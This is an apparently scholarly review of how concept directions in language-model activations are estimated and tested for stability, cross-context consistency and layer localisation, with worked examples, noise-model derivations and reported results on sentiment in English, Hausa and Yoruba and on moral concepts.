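# Stability, cross-context consistency and layer localisation of concept directions in language models

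## Concept directions and the three properties

A concept direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal activations that researchers take to represent a human-understandable concept, such as positive sentiment, truthfulness or refusal. Researchers measure how far the model's internal state lies along the direction to detect the concept, or push the state along the direction to change what the model writes. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers on finding a concept's representation and then using it to control the model.

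Both uses assume that the direction reflects the concept rather than the particular sentences, prompt format or layer used to compute it. Three properties bear on this assumption: direction stability, cross-context consistency and layer localisation. The field has no agreed definitions of these properties, so those below are working definitions.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has two parts: an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on one token at a time. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from that vector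 and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. For each token it is the starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the two parts of layer $k$, and $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. (The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step before each part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same simplification, on the ground that neighbouring linear operations can absorb most of it.)

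An activation contains hundreds of numbers in a small model and can contain tens of thousands in a large one. A sentence of 20 tokens in a model with 32 layers yields 640 activations, so anyone who wants one activation to represent the sentence has to choose a layer and a token. Researchers commonly use the last token or average over all of them. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) numbers the vector that enters a layer, while other papers number the vector that leaves it, so "layer 13" can be off by one between papers.

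Because layers add to the stream, whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it. The additive design also means that the individual coordinates have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, together with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. This is one reason researchers look for directions rather than individual coordinates.

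### From contrast pairs to a direction

To find a direction, researchers usually start from contrast pairs, which are pairs of inputs meant to differ only in whether the concept is present. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade et al., 2026) pairs a pleased message with an annoyed message about the same topic. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) uses multiple-choice questions. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and once followed by the letter of the other answer.

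The researcher runs both members of each pair through the model and records one activation for each, at a chosen layer and token. Subtracting one from the other removes whatever the two have in common, and averaging over many pairs evens out what is peculiar to any one of them. For $n$ pairs:

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i^+ - h_i^-), \qquad \hat d = \frac{\bar\Delta}{\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

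The vector $\hat d$, which has length one, is the difference-in-means direction. An invented example in two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Suppose that three pairs of reviews produce these activations at some layer:

| Subject of the pair | Positive review | Negative review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | (6, 3) | (1, 1) | (5, 2) |
| Soup | (5, 7) | (2, 4) | (3, 3) |
| Hotel | (7, 5) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |

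The average difference is (4, 3). Its length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the direction is (0.8, 0.6). A new input's score is its projection onto this direction, calculated by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. For example, a review of a train journey with coordinates (6, 4) scores 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 7.2. The positive reviews in the table average 7.8 and the negative ones 2.8, so a cut-off halfway between them, at 5.3, classifies the train review as positive.

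Subtraction only removes what the two members of a pair share. If every positive review were also longer than its partner, the average difference would mix length with sentiment, and the calculation alone would not be enough to detect this. Similarly, if the sycophantic answer in the multiple-choice design were always A, the result would partly be a direction for the letter A.

### Reading with a probe, writing with a steering vector

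Besides projection, a linear probe can also read a concept out of an activation. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced these probes, which are linear classifiers trained on activations with known labels. A typical probe computes $w \cdot h + b$ and converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to make the probabilities fit the labels, and $w$, scaled to length one, is also a direction. It may differ from the difference-in-means direction, because probe training reduces classification errors and the difference-in-means method does not take them into account.

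Writing with a concept direction means adding a steering vector $v$ to an activation $h$ while the model is running. The result is $h + cv$, where the coefficient $c$ sets the strength and the sign. Panickssery and colleagues add their mean difference at one layer, at every token position after the user's prompt. In the invented example, adding (4, 3) to the negative film review's activation gives (5, 4), and the score rises from 1.4 to 6.4, past the cut-off. The higher score follows from the arithmetic, but whether the model then writes more cheerfully has to be tested.

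*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes in its summary of common methods that the same vector can be used to read a concept, by projection, and to write it, by addition. But the best vector for one purpose may be a poor choice for the other, as *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates with two features, "cat" and "happy". As a made-up numerical example, suppose the model adds (1, 0) to an activation when "cat" is present and (1, 1) when "happy" is. Adding (1, 0) writes "cat", but reading "cat" without interference from "happy" requires a vector perpendicular to (1, 1). One such vector is (1, −1), whose dot product is 1 with the "cat" vector and 0 with the "happy" vector. It is 45 degrees from the vector used for writing "cat".

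Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, put the point more generally. If an invertible matrix $A$ changes the coordinates of activation space, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, while a probe's weights $w$ become $A^{-\top}w$. The two are therefore different kinds of mathematical object, even though both are stored as lists of $d$ numbers.

### The linear representation hypothesis

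Using one direction for all inputs rests on an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three meanings in circulation: that the differences between matched pairs all lie along one line, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. They built their formal version on counterfactual pairs, which differ in the value of one concept and in nothing else, as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" do. Put generally, a concept has a linear representation if there is a single vector $v$ such that, for every counterfactual pair,

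$$h(x^+) - h(x^-) = \alpha v, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

The hypothesis requires the direction to be the same for every pair, though the multiplier $\alpha$ may vary. The invented reviews satisfy it only roughly, since (5, 2) points in a different direction from (3, 3) and (4, 4).

Park and colleagues state the definition twice, once for the vectors of the model's possible next words and once for the vectors that represent its input. The input-side definition requires a pair of contexts that changes the probability of the target concept without affecting any concept that can vary independently of it. They use the output-side definition to prove that a linear probe can recover the log-odds of "queen" against "king" from the input's vector, with the concept's vector as the weights. They use the input-side definition to prove that steering by adding the concept's vector makes the target concept more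 probable without changing the probabilities of the independent concepts.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proofs cover only the last layer, just before the model picks a word, while much probing and steering takes place in the middle layers. The hypothesis still needs to be tested there. Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every concept has a direction, from a weak form, in which some concepts do. The weak form is close to unfalsifiable because any concept found to lack a direction can be counted as an exception. They therefore recommend making claims about one concept at a time and naming the model, layer, concept and dataset each time.

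### Cosine similarity and its chance level

To say how nearly two directions agree, researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Its value depends on the choice of inner product, which training does not determine; the Euclidean one is usually the default. In the invented example, the film pair's difference has a cosine of 0.97 with the average direction, and the differences for the other two pairs each have a cosine of 0.99.

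A cosine means little without a chance level, and intuition from two or three dimensions overestimates that level in high dimensions. For two directions drawn uniformly at random in $d$ dimensions, the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. To see why, let one direction be the first coordinate axis and represent the other by a vector of length one, so that the cosine is that vector's first coordinate. The vector's squared coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages $1/d$, so a typical coordinate has size $1/\sqrt{d}$. In two dimensions that is 0.71, so large cosines are common by chance. With $d$ = 4,096 it is 1/64, or about 0.016. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) show in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* that, as the dimension grows, the angles between random vectors follow an approximately normal distribution centred on 90 degrees, with a width that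 shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$.

A cosine of 0.05 between two directions in 4,096 dimensions is about three standard deviations from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the angle between them is still 87 degrees. Two directions can be more similar than chance would predict and still have almost nothing in common.

The figure of 0.016 may also be too low, because it assumes that directions are equally likely to point anywhere. If a model's activations vary far more along some axes than others, directions computed from them will tend to align with those axes, whatever the concept. If the variation were spread evenly over only 100 dimensions, the standard deviation would be 0.1. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026), a study of image models, takes its chance level from randomly matched pairs of real images instead of using the formula.

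### Three questions about a direction

A concept direction is stable if a new sample of the same kind gives nearly the same direction. Three other reviews from the same source would shift (0.8, 0.6) at least a little. If they gave something nearly perpendicular, the original direction reflected the particular film, soup and hotel reviewed rather than sentiment. The usual measure is the cosine between directions from separate samples.

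Cross-context consistency is whether a concept direction still holds when the kind of data changes, for example from reviews to private messages, from English to Yoruba, from a bare sentence to a chat format, or from the first turn of a conversation to the twentieth. One can compute a direction separately in each context and compare the two, or apply a direction from one context to the other and check whether its scores still separate positive from negative examples. The two tests can disagree, since a direction can rotate considerably between contexts and still sort examples correctly. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) illustrates the difference from stability: swapping the items inside a fixed prompt wrapper tests stability, and swapping the wrapper tests consistency.

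Layer localisation concerns the layers at which a concept direction exists. "Exist" can mean that the concept is readable from a layer's activations, or that changing those activations along the direction changes the output. Lee and colleagues treat the first as a claim about the formation of a representation and the second as a claim about its use. A concept is localised to the extent that only particular layers pass the chosen test. Because all layers add to the same residual stream, a researcher can also compute a direction at one layer and look for it at another, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) defends this step for that reason. However, the direction may not have the same meaning at the second layer.

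### Why probe accuracy leaves the questions open

Papers often support a direction with a probe's accuracy, the share of test examples that it classifies correctly. High accuracy shows that a linear rule can recover the label from the activations, on data like the training data, but the direction can still be unstable. In the invented example, the vector (7, −2) gives the positive reviews scores of 36, 21 and 39 and the negative ones 5, 6 and 19, so a cut-off at 20 makes no mistakes. The vector (2, 7) gives the positive reviews 33, 59 and 49 and the negative ones 9, 32 and 13, so a cut-off between 32 and 33 also makes no mistakes, even though the two vectors are perpendicular and have a cosine of 0.

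Many different directions can fit six points, but many can also fit a few hundred examples in several thousand dimensions. Testing on new examples rules out only some of them, because a concept tends to come with several cues in a text (words of praise, exclamation marks, a recommendation at the end) and a probe may do well by using any of them. Said and colleagues similarly suggest that different samples may contain different predictive features, though they did not design their experiment to test this.

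Accuracy is also weak evidence of how a probe will perform in other contexts when the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. Park and colleagues imagine a text collection in which the French passages are disproportionately about men. A gender probe trained on it could learn to treat French as a sign that a passage is about men. The probe would keep its accuracy on any test set with the same imbalance but lose some accuracy on test sets without it.

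The residual stream makes it hard to localise a concept to particular layers. If layer 5 adds a component for sentiment and no later layer removes it, a probe can succeed at layers 6, 20 and 30. Success at layer 20 does not show that layer 20 does anything with sentiment, or that the model uses the component at all.

A claim that a concept has a stable location, such as "truthfulness sits at layer 15 along this direction", needs all three properties, because any of them can be missing while the others hold. Contrast pairs whose positive member is always longer could give a highly reproducible direction that fails once the lengths are balanced. A direction can be stable across samples and contexts but equally readable and equally effective at all layers, so that it has no particular location. A layer can also score best in a comparison of layers even though the direction found there changes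 with every sample, so the result does not locate any particular direction. The measurements also depend on one another. When directions from two languages have a low cosine, the model may represent the concept differently in each language, or both estimates may be noisy, and distinguishing these explanations requires measuring stability within each language.

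## Whether a new sample gives the same direction

Testing directly whether a direction is stable would require a second dataset made in the same way as the first. Researchers seldom have one, so they split or resample the data they have. The three main procedures all produce a cosine similarity, but on different scales, so a value that indicates a fairly stable direction under one procedure can result from pure noise under another.

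### Three procedures

In the formulas below, $S$ is a set of $n$ contrast pairs and $\hat d(S)$ is the direction computed from it.

Split-half agreement compares two directions that have no data in common. The researcher divides the pairs at random into two halves, computes a direction from each half and takes the cosine between the two. A single division may be lucky or unlucky, so the researcher repeats this for $B$ random divisions and averages the results:

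$$r = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \hat d(S_b)\cdot \hat d(\bar S_b)$$

Here $S_b$ and $\bar S_b$ are the two halves in division $b$. Said and colleagues use 100 divisions and keep all pairs that share a topic in the same half.

The bootstrap, a general statistical technique, imitates new samples by drawing from the existing one. The researcher draws $n$ times from the $n$ pairs and puts each pair back after drawing it, so some pairs appear two or three times and about 37% do not appear at all. The direction from this resample, $S^*_b$, is then set against the direction from the full data:

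$$c_{\text{boot}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \hat d(S^*_b)\cdot \hat d(S)$$

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) draws 200 resamples for each direction and counts it as stable if the average cosine is above 0.8.

A convergence curve shows how the direction settles as the sample grows. The researcher computes a reference direction from all the pairs, draws random subsets of $m$ pairs without putting any back, and averages the cosine between the subset directions and the reference:

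$$c(m) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \hat d(S_b^{(m)})\cdot \hat d(S)$$

The curve plots $c(m)$ against $m$. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses a reference of 500 pairs and draws 25 subsets of each size.

### Why the same data give different numbers

A simple model shows how the three measures are related. Suppose that each pair difference is the sum of a fixed vector $\mu$, the same for every pair, and some noise that varies from pair to pair:

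$$\Delta_i = \mu + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \lVert\mu\rVert = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon_i\rVert^2 = 16$$

The noise stands for everything else that differs between the two members of a pair, such as the choice of words. With a total variance of 16, it is typically about four times as long as the signal. The numbers are invented, so the results that follow from them are illustrations, not measurements of any language model.

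Averaging over $n$ independent pairs leaves $\mu$ unchanged and reduces the variance of the noise to $16/n$. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves the same rate for a related case, in which the researcher subtracts the average activation of $N$ random examples from the average of a fixed set of concept examples. The total variance of the result is the total variance of the random examples divided by $N$. Because the concept examples are fixed, the theorem leaves out the error from sampling them.

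In high dimensions, independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another and to $\mu$, so the squared length of their sum with $\mu$ is close to the sum of their squared lengths. With 100 pairs, the noise in the average has variance 0.16, so the average has squared length $1 + 0.16 = 1.16$. Its cosine with the true direction is therefore $1/\sqrt{1.16}$, or about 0.93.

For split-half agreement, each half has 50 pairs, so the noise in its average has variance 0.32 and the average has squared length 1.32. The two averages share only $\mu$, so their dot product is about 1 and their cosine is 1/1.32, or 0.76.

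A bootstrap resample behaves differently. Its average is the full-data average plus new noise, of variance about 0.16, that comes from the redrawing. What the two averages share is now the whole full-data average, including its error. The dot product is 1.16, the squared lengths are 1.16 and 1.32, and the cosine is

$$\frac{1.16}{\sqrt{1.16 \times 1.32}} = \sqrt{\frac{1.16}{1.32}} \approx 0.94$$

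The same reasoning for a subset of $m$ pairs out of $N$ gives a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+16/N)/(1+16/m)}$. This matches the bootstrap formula when $m = N/2$, so a bootstrap cosine is roughly the point on a convergence curve where the subset contains half of the reference pairs.

| Number of pairs | Cosine with the true direction | Split-half agreement | Bootstrap cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
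| 50 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 400 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Any number, no signal | – | about 0 | about 0.71 |

The last row shows the case where $\mu$ is zero, so the pairs have no direction in common. The two halves then give unrelated noise vectors, whose cosine averages about 0. The bootstrap cosine is still $\sqrt{0.16/0.32}$, or 0.71, because every resample is drawn from the full data and shares its sampling noise. The number of pairs cancels out of this ratio, so a larger sample does not lower it. For a convergence curve, the no-signal value is $\sqrt{m/N}$. With a reference of 500 pairs, this is 0.45 for subsets of 100 and 0.55 for subsets of 150. Every convergence curve reaches 1 when the subset contains all the pairs, so only the speed of the rise is informative.

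### From half the data to all of it

Split-half agreement has a bias in the other direction. It describes directions computed from half the data, while the researcher will normally use a direction computed from all of it. The Spearman–Brown correction, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 in work on mental tests, estimates the agreement between two new samples of full size:

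$$g(r) = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

The formula follows from the noise model. If the noise in each half has variance $a$, then $r = 1/(1+a)$. Doubling the sample halves this variance, so agreement becomes $1/(1+a/2)$, and substituting $a = 1/r - 1$ gives $2r/(1+r)$. In the example, a split-half agreement of 0.76 becomes 0.86, which is the expected cosine between two noisy directions, each estimated from 100 pairs. The expected cosine between one noisy direction and the true, noise-free direction is the square root of 0.86, or 0.93, the figure in the table.

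For a sample $k$ times as large, the general form of the correction is $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$. The same formula relates the cosine between single pair differences to the cosine between averages. In the noise model, two individual pair differences have a cosine of only 1/17, or 0.06, and so are about 87 degrees apart. With $k$ = 50, the formula gives a cosine of 0.76 between the averages of two sets of 50 pairs. The average of 100 such pairs lies within 22 degrees of the common direction, so weak agreement between individual pairs does not rule out a common direction.

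These formulas assume that the noise is independent across pairs. This is often untrue, because datasets tend to contain several pairs about the same subject or by the same writer. Suppose that the 100 pairs cover 25 topics, with four pairs each, and that half of the noise variance is shared within a topic and half is specific to each pair. The direction from all 100 pairs then has a cosine of 0.85 with the true direction, compared with 0.93 under independent noise, because the topic noise is averaged over only 25 topics. If the split keeps all pairs on a topic in the same half, split-half agreement is 0.56, and applying the correction and then the square root correctly gives 0.85.

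If each half instead receives two pairs from every topic, both halves contain the same topic noise, and agreement rises to 0.89. The correction and the square root then give 0.97, which is too high. This split would produce an agreement of 0.67 even with no signal, because the no-signal value is near zero only if the halves are independent.

### Sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba

Said and colleagues applied the split-half procedure to their pleased and annoyed messages in three languages. For each language, they had 100 pairs on 25 topics, written by native speakers who had not seen the English sentences. They tested three sizes of Google's open model Gemma 4 and Jacaranda Health's AfroLlama.

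They used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen to measure agreement. Using the same topics for both would have favoured layers whose agreement was high by chance. They also excluded layers where the sentiment direction overlapped too much with a direction for sentence length. Each split of the fifteen topics put seven topics (28 pairs) in one half and eight (32 pairs) in the other. They also trained a probe on the 40 pairs from the first ten topics and tested it on the 60 pairs from the other fifteen. The table gives their split-half agreement at the final token, with the probe's accuracy at the same layer in brackets.

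| Model | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.852 (0.983) | 0.703 (0.767) | 0.101 (0.625) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.870 (1.000) | 0.762 (0.808) | 0.399 (0.683) |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.804 (0.992) | 0.598 (0.808) | 0.185 (0.625) |
| AfroLlama | 0.737 (0.967) | 0.589 (0.867) | 0.329 (0.742) |

Agreement ranged from 0.737 to 0.870 in English, from 0.589 to 0.762 in Hausa and from 0.101 to 0.399 in Yoruba. To test how much this depended on the choice of topics, Said and colleagues repeated the layer selection and evaluation with twenty different allocations of topics to the two roles. Agreement was highest in English and lowest in Yoruba in all 77 comparisons that had a usable layer for every language. This shows that the order does not depend on a particular choice of topics, but it is not a replication with new data, because the twenty allocations reuse the same 100 pairs.

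The individual values varied much more than the order. For Gemma 4 E2B in Yoruba, agreement ranged from −0.117 to 0.275, and the procedure selected twelve different layers across eighteen usable allocations. For three of the four models, the Hausa figure in the table is the highest of all twenty allocations, and the Hausa median for E2B is 0.563, compared with 0.703 in the table. The English medians are close to the values in the table.

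Averaging the activations over all tokens, instead of using only the final token's, gave lower agreement for every English and Hausa model in the main allocation. In English, agreement fell most for the 12B model, from 0.804 to 0.473. The order of the languages was also less consistent, holding in 56 of 65 complete comparisons.

The lowest agreement in the table is 0.101, for E2B in Yoruba, where the probe accuracy is 0.625. The 95% interval for the agreement is −0.100 to 0.302, which includes zero. The interval for the accuracy is 0.542 to 0.717, which is above the chance level of 0.5. So there is evidence that the activations contain some information about sentiment, but hardly any that two samples of this size would give the same direction.

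The noise model suggests how this can happen. Instability depends on the total noise over all dimensions, whereas a classifier that projects onto one direction meets only the noise along that direction. In the invented example, let the noise be spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. Its standard deviation along any one direction is then √(16/4,096), or 0.0625. Now take a direction computed from a single pair. It has a cosine of 0.24 with the true direction, so a new pair's difference has an average projection of 0.24 onto it, almost four standard deviations above zero. This direction would rank the positive member above the negative one in nearly every new pair, even though directions from two different pairs have a cosine of only 0.06. If the noise filled only 100 dimensions, the same direction would rank about 73% of new pairs correctly. (Ranking the two members of a pair is easier than classifying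 messages one at a time, as the probes had to do.)

Low agreement in a small sample does not show that the model has no sentiment direction in Yoruba. If the noise model held, an agreement of 0.101 between halves of about 30 pairs would imply a noise variance of about 267, compared with about 5 for the same model in English. Estimating a direction with a cosine of 0.95 to the true one would then take about 50 pairs in English and about 2,500 in Yoruba. But the interval around 0.101 is so wide that the real requirement could be far smaller, or there could be no common direction, and only more data would settle the question. Said and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind the Spearman–Brown correction may not hold for these activations.

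The experiment also does not explain why the languages differ. The models' tokenizers split Yoruba words into more pieces (2.6 to 2.9 tokens per word, against 1.1 in English), but the models have probably also seen much less Yoruba in training. Three authors per language wrote separate blocks of topics, so differences between topics may partly reflect differences between authors.

### Moral concepts, layer by layer

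Reblitz-Richardson used the bootstrap to test at which layers directions for moral concepts are stable. The concepts were the six "foundations" of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgements to concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Each foundation had 32 training pairs, which matched a sentence with moral content to a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. The model was OLMo-2 1B, an open model from the institute Ai2 with 16 layers and 2,048-dimensional activations.

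The directions were the weights of linear probes, each with 2,049 parameters and trained on only 64 sentences. Because so few sentences might not determine the direction, Reblitz-Richardson tested stability separately from accuracy. Accuracy was at least 0.875 for every foundation at every layer.

In layers 0 to 2, the bootstrap cosines for all six foundations were between 0.740 and 0.796, below the threshold of 0.8. Four foundations were below the threshold at layer 3, two at layer 4 and one at layer 5. In layers 6 to 15, every value was above 0.8 except the one for authority at layer 8 (0.792). The highest value in any layer was 0.852. Reblitz-Richardson takes the rise to mean that directions become better determined as the model's representations become more specialised, and bases the main geometric findings on layers 6 to 15. A larger model, OLMo-2 7B, gave a similar range, from 0.72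 to 0.85, and 110 of its 192 combinations of foundation and layer passed the threshold.

All of these values are not far above 0.71, the value expected for difference-in-means directions when there is no signal. If the formulas for difference-in-means applied, a bootstrap cosine of 0.8 would correspond to a split-half agreement of 0.28 and a cosine of 0.66 with the true direction. Directions about 49 degrees from the true one would then pass the threshold.

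However, the formulas may not apply, because a trained probe is not an average. It can give some examples far more weight than others, and its result depends on the random numbers used to start training. Reblitz-Richardson did not fix these numbers across runs, so part of the variation between resamples may come from training rather than the data. That would lower the cosines and make the directions look less stable than they are. When Reblitz-Richardson tracked the six directions over the language model's training, their average cosine jumped between 0.28 and 0.38 in an early version of the analysis that did not fix the random numbers. The jumps disappeared once the numbers were fixed.

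The no-signal value for these probes could therefore be higher or lower than 0.71. One could measure it by swapping the labels "moral" and "neutral" in a random selection of the pairs, training a probe on the result, running the same 200 resamples, and repeating the whole process with many random selections. A bootstrap cosine of 0.82 would be good evidence of a reproducible direction if shuffled labels typically gave 0.72, but very weak evidence if they gave 0.80. Reblitz-Richardson reports no such baseline for the bootstrap cosines. The probes' high accuracy on new sentences shows that they picked up a real difference between moral and neutral text, but it remains uncertain how precisely 32 pairs determine the direction.

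The baseline matters even more for a second set of probes in the same work, which covers fifteen kinds of moral dilemma with 16 training pairs each. Because the samples were smaller, Reblitz-Richardson lowered the threshold to 0.7, and 239 of 240 combinations of dilemma and layer passed. Difference-in-means directions computed from pure noise would be expected to pass this threshold too.

### How many pairs a steering vector needs

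Braun used convergence curves to study how many contrast pairs are enough to compute a steering vector. The data were 36 sets of questions about behaviours and attitudes, such as preferring ten dollars now to a hundred in a week. Braun paired the answers as Panickssery and colleagues did, and recorded Llama 2 7B Chat's layer 13 activations at the answer.

For most of the 36 datasets, the direction computed from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the reference direction computed from 500 pairs. With 150 pairs, the cosine was above 0.95. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most datasets and used 250 in the other experiments.

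The subsets were drawn from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which raises these cosines, but not by enough to overturn the conclusion. If there were no signal, subsets of 150 pairs would have a cosine of only 0.55 with the reference, well below 0.95. A noise model fitted to a cosine of exactly 0.95 has a noise variance of about 24. Under that model, a direction from 150 pairs has a cosine of 0.93 with the true direction, and the split-half agreement of the same 150 pairs would be 0.76. Because the curves average over random subsets of one dataset, they would not reveal a peculiarity that all 500 questions share.

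Braun also measured how well individual pairs agree, by taking the cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector, to test whether this agreement predicts how well steering works. To measure steering success, Braun added the vector while the model answered 500 other questions from the same dataset, and recorded how far the model's preference shifted towards the answer that matches the behaviour. The preference shifted the wrong way on 3% to 50% of questions, depending on the dataset.

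Datasets with higher agreement among their pairs had larger average shifts and fewer questions that shifted the wrong way, and both correlations were statistically significant. The pair differences pointed in similar directions in the six datasets where steering worked best, but were scattered in the six where it worked worst, with some perpendicular to the steering vector.

The convergence curves also tended to rise faster for datasets that were easier to steer. This is hardly independent evidence, because in the noise model the noise-to-signal ratio determines both how well pairs agree and how fast the curves converge.

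With enough pairs, a dataset's average direction is stable even when pair agreement is low, so computing the vector from more data would not necessarily make steering more reliable. Braun's explanation for unreliable steering is that some behaviours do not correspond to a single direction. If half of the questions in a dataset involved one direction and half involved another, perpendicular to it, the average would lie halfway between them, at 45 degrees to each. New samples would reproduce this average, but it would fit none of the questions well.

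Pair agreement can also be low because the two members of a pair differ in ways unrelated to the concept. In the previous section's invented reviews, every pair's difference had a cosine of at least 0.97 with the average direction. If we instead pair the positive film review with the negative soup review, the positive soup review with the negative hotel review, and the positive hotel review with the negative film review, the cosines become 0.63, 0.82 and 1.00. The average difference is still (4, 3), because it depends only on the two group averages. Braun notes this sensitivity to pairing.

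In Braun's data, both members of a pair share the same question, which removes most unrelated differences. But the answer that matches the behaviour can be A in one question and B in another. Subtraction then adds an "A rather than B" component to some differences and its opposite to others, which lowers the agreement between pairs regardless of the behaviour. The correlation between this agreement and steering success is useful for predicting which datasets will produce effective steering, but it does not establish that steering fails because the behaviour lacks a single direction.

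### What to report

Said and colleagues report a split-half agreement of 0.852 for English sentiment in Gemma 4 E2B, and Reblitz-Richardson reports the same figure as the bootstrap cosine for the foundation of sanctity at the last layer of OLMo-2 1B. If the difference-in-means formulas applied to both, the bootstrap figure would correspond to a split-half agreement of 0.45. A stability figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher names the procedure and says how many pairs went into each of the two directions being compared.

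The report should also describe how the data are grouped. If several pairs share a topic, an author or a template, the whole group should go into one half, and a bootstrap should draw whole groups instead of single pairs. The number of groups matters as much as the number of pairs, since 100 pairs on five topics give little evidence about a sixth topic.

Researchers should report a no-signal value with the result, particularly for bootstrap cosines, convergence curves and trained probes. For difference-in-means directions, they can compute it by randomly swapping the labels within pairs, which reverses the sign of each swapped pair's difference. Pairs that share a topic should be swapped together, because swapping them separately would break up their shared noise and make the no-signal value too low. If the layer was chosen for its high agreement, researchers should repeat the choice for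 every shuffled dataset, or make it on separate data, as Said and colleagues did.

Finally, the figure needs an interval that reflects what a new sample might give. The spread across random divisions or subsets does not provide this, because they all reuse the same pairs. The error bars on Braun's curves, for example, show the variation between 25 subsets of one set of 500, and would shrink to nothing as the subsets approached the full 500. Said and colleagues use the jackknife, which leaves out one topic at a time and recalculates the agreement. If $T_{(-j)}$ is the result without topic $j$, $\bar T$ is the average of these results and $m$ is the number of topics, the standard error is

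$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(T_{(-j)} - \bar T\right)^2}$$

With fifteen topics, the 95% interval extends about 2.14 standard errors on each side of the estimate. In simulations where the true value was known, intervals of this kind contained it between 93.3% and 99.7% of the time. For English sentiment in Gemma 4 E2B, the interval runs from 0.792 to 0.911. This interval treats the chosen layer as fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which layer a new sample would select.

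## How the estimation method and further training change the direction

A direction can change even when the sample stays the same, because two methods can produce different vectors from the same activations, and further training changes the activations.

### Why two methods disagree

The difference-in-means method uses only the averages of the two classes. Linear discriminant analysis, an older classification method, also uses the way activations vary within each class. It multiplies the mean difference $\delta$ by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

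$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

For an invented example in two dimensions, let the mean difference be (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

The discriminant points along (1, −0.9). Its cosine with the mean difference is 1/√1.81, or 0.74, so the two vectors are 42 degrees apart.

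The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so it can't classify examples on its own, but its noise is strongly correlated with the noise in the first coordinate. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first therefore cancels most of the noise. The class averages stay 1 apart, while the standard deviation falls from 1 to √0.19, or about 0.44. If the activations follow a normal distribution, a cut-off halfway between the averages classifies 69% of examples correctly along (1, 0) and 87% along (1, −0.9).

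For steering, the mean difference, (1, 0), is the more natural choice, because adding it to the average negative activation gives the average positive one. The discriminant, (1, −0.9), describes how to detect the concept against background variation. Adding it instead also lowers the second coordinate, in which the classes do not differ on average. The result has the first coordinate of a typical positive example, but its second coordinate is about two standard deviations below the usual value for such examples.

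The two directions coincide if the noise is equally strong in every direction. Logistic regression, a common way to train a linear probe, behaves much like the discriminant when data are plentiful. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the log-odds of the positive class are a linear function of the activation with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and a logistic probe estimates these weights.

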